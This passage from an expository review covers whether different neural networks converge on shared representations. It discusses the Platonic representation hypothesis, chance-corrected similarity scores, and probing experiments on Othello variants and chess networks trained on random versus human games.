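All these networks would still play ordinary chess, so the experiment couldn't show what the rules contribute. Researchers have to change the rules to learn that, as one group has done in Othello.

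### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give a general version of the idea that the world itself makes networks alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that networks with different training data, objectives and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a red ball and the words "a red ball" come from the same fact, so a vision model and a language model that both learn enough should arrange such facts in the same way.

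They measure this with nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the k inputs with the closest activations in each model, then calculate the share of inputs that appear in both lists. If four of a position's ten nearest neighbours in one chess network were also among its ten nearest in another, that position would score 0.4.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They also gave vision models images from Wikipedia and language models the captions, and found that the language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models. They suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave fewer possibilities. They also suggest that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.

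Chess is a convenient test because the underlying reality is fully known. But a chess network has only one main task, so the argument that training on many tasks pushes models toward the same representations is weaker here. The small-board network drew almost all its games with only a weak linear representation of check, which suggests that one task can leave room for different solutions.

Different inputs may also carry different information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) criticises the Platonic argument for assuming that every view of the world corresponds one to one with the underlying events. Huh and colleagues themselves note that touch can convey shape but not colour. In chess, the moves determine the position, but different move orders can lead to the same position, as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 do. A move-text model can use the order, for example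 to estimate how strong the players are, while a network that sees only the current board can't. Even ideal versions of the two networks could therefore differ.

### Networks that predict what happens next

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the hypothesis to networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. This task is closer to chess, where a position and a move determine the next position.

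Each of their models combined a fixed image encoder, which turned a picture into activations, with a six-layer transformer that learned to predict the activations of the next picture. The researchers used three families of transformer encoder (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and one convolutional encoder, ResNet. They trained a separate predictor for each encoder in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. They chose the predictor that used the smallest DINOv2 encoder as the reference.

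During training, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to the reference in most environments. The encoders were already somewhat alike, so Li and colleagues checked whether the predictors' similarity came only from them. After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less alike than the encoders, but after ten passes they had often become more alike again. Training therefore seems to have created some of the similarity, although the similarity didn't rise steadily with longer training.

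The ResNet predictor remained the least similar to the reference throughout. Its weak performance could be part of the reason, since it did worst in four of the five environments. But in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more than the predictors with the three larger DINOv2 encoders, and was still the least similar. This suggests that the encoder's design matters too. All the predictors shared one design, so the experiment can't show how much of their similarity came from that design rather than from the environment.

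### How much similarity arises by chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

Linear CKA scores depend partly on width, the number of activations in a layer. If two networks each have d unrelated, equally variable activations and researchers compare them on n positions, linear CKA is about d / (n + d) by chance. With 512 activations, as in Karvonen's chess networks, that is 0.34 for 1,000 positions and 0.05 for 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the chance level would usually be lower, but it still differs from network to network.

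Deeper networks make the problem worse when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two eight-layer networks give 64 chances of a high score, and two 16-layer networks give 256.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each position is paired with a random position in the other, and repeat the entire comparison. If the original analysis chose the best pair of layers, every shuffled analysis must do the same. After many shuffles, they take a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescale the observed score s:

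calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For example, a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.34 becomes 0.06 / 0.66, or about 0.09.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on that measure, since two random lists of ten neighbours would overlap by only about 1%. They therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

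Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA, because the chance level of a best match grows with the number of directions in which the activations vary. For the first LLaMA models, the correction turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), and they could predict this drop from the features of each model alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of choosing the best match, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

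Shi and colleagues also show that nearest-neighbour overlap depends on the number of inputs. A position's ten nearest neighbours cover a wider area when they are drawn from 1,000 positions than from 100,000, so the larger test measures agreement on finer differences. Studies of chess networks would need to use the same number of positions for their scores to be comparable.

Shuffling all the positions freely would be too easy a test in chess. It would pair openings with endgames, so two networks that had only the number of pieces on the board in common would still score above chance. Gröger and colleagues warn that shuffles need to be restricted when the inputs are related. For chess, this could mean swapping only positions with the same move number and material, and taking at most one position from each game.

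Even a well-calibrated score doesn't determine what the networks represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they mistake a horse for a dog in poor light, correlation alone doesn't explain why the state stands for dogs. A probe for king safety has the same problem if it picks up which side is winning, even when two networks agree. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state, which causal interventions test.

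### Othello with different rules

Chawla and colleagues changed the rules directly and used interventions to find out what the networks did with the result. They defined a game by its starting position, its rule for legal moves and its rule for updating the board, then created three variants of Othello:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two end discs of a trapped line change colour. If a move traps four discs, ordinary Othello flips all four, but NoMidFlip leaves the middle two alone.
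- In DelFlank, trapped discs leave the board. The starting position is different, and a legal move only has to be next to one of the player's own discs.
- Iago has the same rules as Othello, but the names of the squares are scrambled.

For each variant, an eight-layer transformer was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves from that variant and 20 million from ordinary Othello. The input included no label for the game. Separate probes were then fitted for each game in the same network, and their directions for features such as "my disc on c3" were compared using cosine similarity.

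| Variant compared with Othello | Similarity of the probe directions | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Slightly higher |
| DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | About 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled probes, for comparison | About 0.03 | About 0.68 |

To test whether the network uses these directions interchangeably, the researchers edited the board in one game with probes from the other. They changed a disc's owner or removed the disc, then checked the predicted moves against the legal moves on the edited board. Probes from the wrong game worked almost as well as probes from the right one. This isn't surprising for NoMidFlip, because the directions were already almost the same. The result is more informative for DelFlank, whose directions differed much more.

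For Iago, the researchers learned one rotation from the network's activations in both versions of the game. When they gave the network an ordinary Othello game and applied the rotation at any one of the first seven layers, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The names of the squares therefore affect only how the board representation is oriented in the network's activations.

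The network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip represented the two games differently where their rules differed. Its directions for an empty square were nearly identical across the games, because a disc never leaves the board in either one. Its directions for "mine" and "yours" differed most on the squares whose state was most likely to differ between the games. By the last layer, that probability explained 95% of the variation across squares in how far the directions differed.

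The network also inferred which game a sequence came from. Many sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced this inference to a small group of components in layers 4 and 5. The feed-forward part of layer 4 responds to squares where the games imply different discs, and one attention head in layer 5 passes the information on. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, 48% went to ordinary Othello moves before any intervention. Pushing these components towards Othello raised that share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. The same edit to another head in layer 5 had no effect.

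DelFlank produced a different result. Random DelFlank games quickly become impossible in ordinary Othello, so a long sequence that fits both games is almost certainly Othello. On such sequences, probes at layer 5 read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the network towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%, while a similar push at layer 5 hardly changed the network's moves. So whether the network kept both boards depended on the rules and on how often the training games made both boards useful.

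These results show that one network can use much the same board for different rules, but not that separate networks would agree, because training a single network on more than one game encourages it to reuse its weights. Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on each game alone, but they trained each network only once and didn't compare the activations of these single-game networks. They have published the models, so a direct comparison is possible. If separate Othello and DelFlank networks turned out to be as similar as two Othello networks with different seeds, the exact rules would matter less than what the games share, such as an 8 × 8 board and two players.

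### Random games and human games

Random legal games follow the rules but contain no strategy, so training on them can separate the effect of the rules from the effects of good play and human habits. Early evidence from Othello seemed to favour training on random games. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT on millions of random games and a second network on 132,921 human games. Karvonen recounts that methods for finding and editing the internal board worked well only on the network trained on random games.

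Karvonen suspected that the collection of human Othello games was too small, and trained chess networks on 120 times as many human games. The board could then be read from the networks, and edits to it worked. This shows that human games can be enough, but the game and the notation also changed, so it doesn't show that size was the problem in Othello.

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven network designs on equal numbers of human and random Othello games. With 20,000 games, all seven made fewer illegal moves after learning from human games. GPT-2's rates were 17.7% for human games and 26.8% for random ones. With all the available data, the order reversed. The rates were about 4% to 6% for human games and below 0.1% for the much larger random collection, which supports the explanation based on size. However, each network was tested on new games of the kind it had learned from, and human games are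 easier to predict. High alignment scores between several of the designs also suggest that networks don't need a shared design to form similar representations, though the scores lack a baseline.

Balogh and Jelasity could read the pieces on the board almost as well from their network trained on 10 million random games as from the one trained on 16 million Lichess games. A network therefore doesn't need to train on good play or human games for its board to be readable. Both networks had the same design and notation, which could still affect how they store the board.

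Balogh and Jelasity didn't probe these networks for strategic concepts, but the rival explanations predict different results. Material balance can be calculated from the pieces on the board, so a probe should find it even in the random-game network. A probe should also find something close to the number of legal moves, because the network has to spread its predictions over them. But predicting random moves doesn't require representing how safe a king is from attack. If a probe found king safety there as easily as in the Lichess network, good play would be a poor explanation for the concept's appearance in AlphaZero.

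The networks' illegal moves are harder to interpret. In a position with 30 legal moves, a perfect predictor of random play gives each a probability of about 3.3%. If a network gives an illegal move 4%, that move becomes its first choice. A network trained on human games might give an obvious recapture 40%, so the same mistake wouldn't affect its choice. The Lichess network could therefore look better at the rules than it is.

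Balogh and Jelasity partly tested this by sampling from each network's four most likely predictions instead of always taking the top one. Against an opponent playing at random, this raised the Lichess network's failure rate from 10.7% to 24.6% of games and the random-game network's from 67.3% to 70.3%, so the gap narrowed but remained large.

When the opponent instead played the moves that the network itself rated most likely, the Lichess network did worse than the random-game network, failing in 62.3% of games with sampling compared with 31.5%. Most of these failures were probably the premature endings described earlier, which training on random games doesn't encourage because none of those games ended by resignation. Two networks trained on Lichess games could share this error because of their training data rather than the rules of chess.
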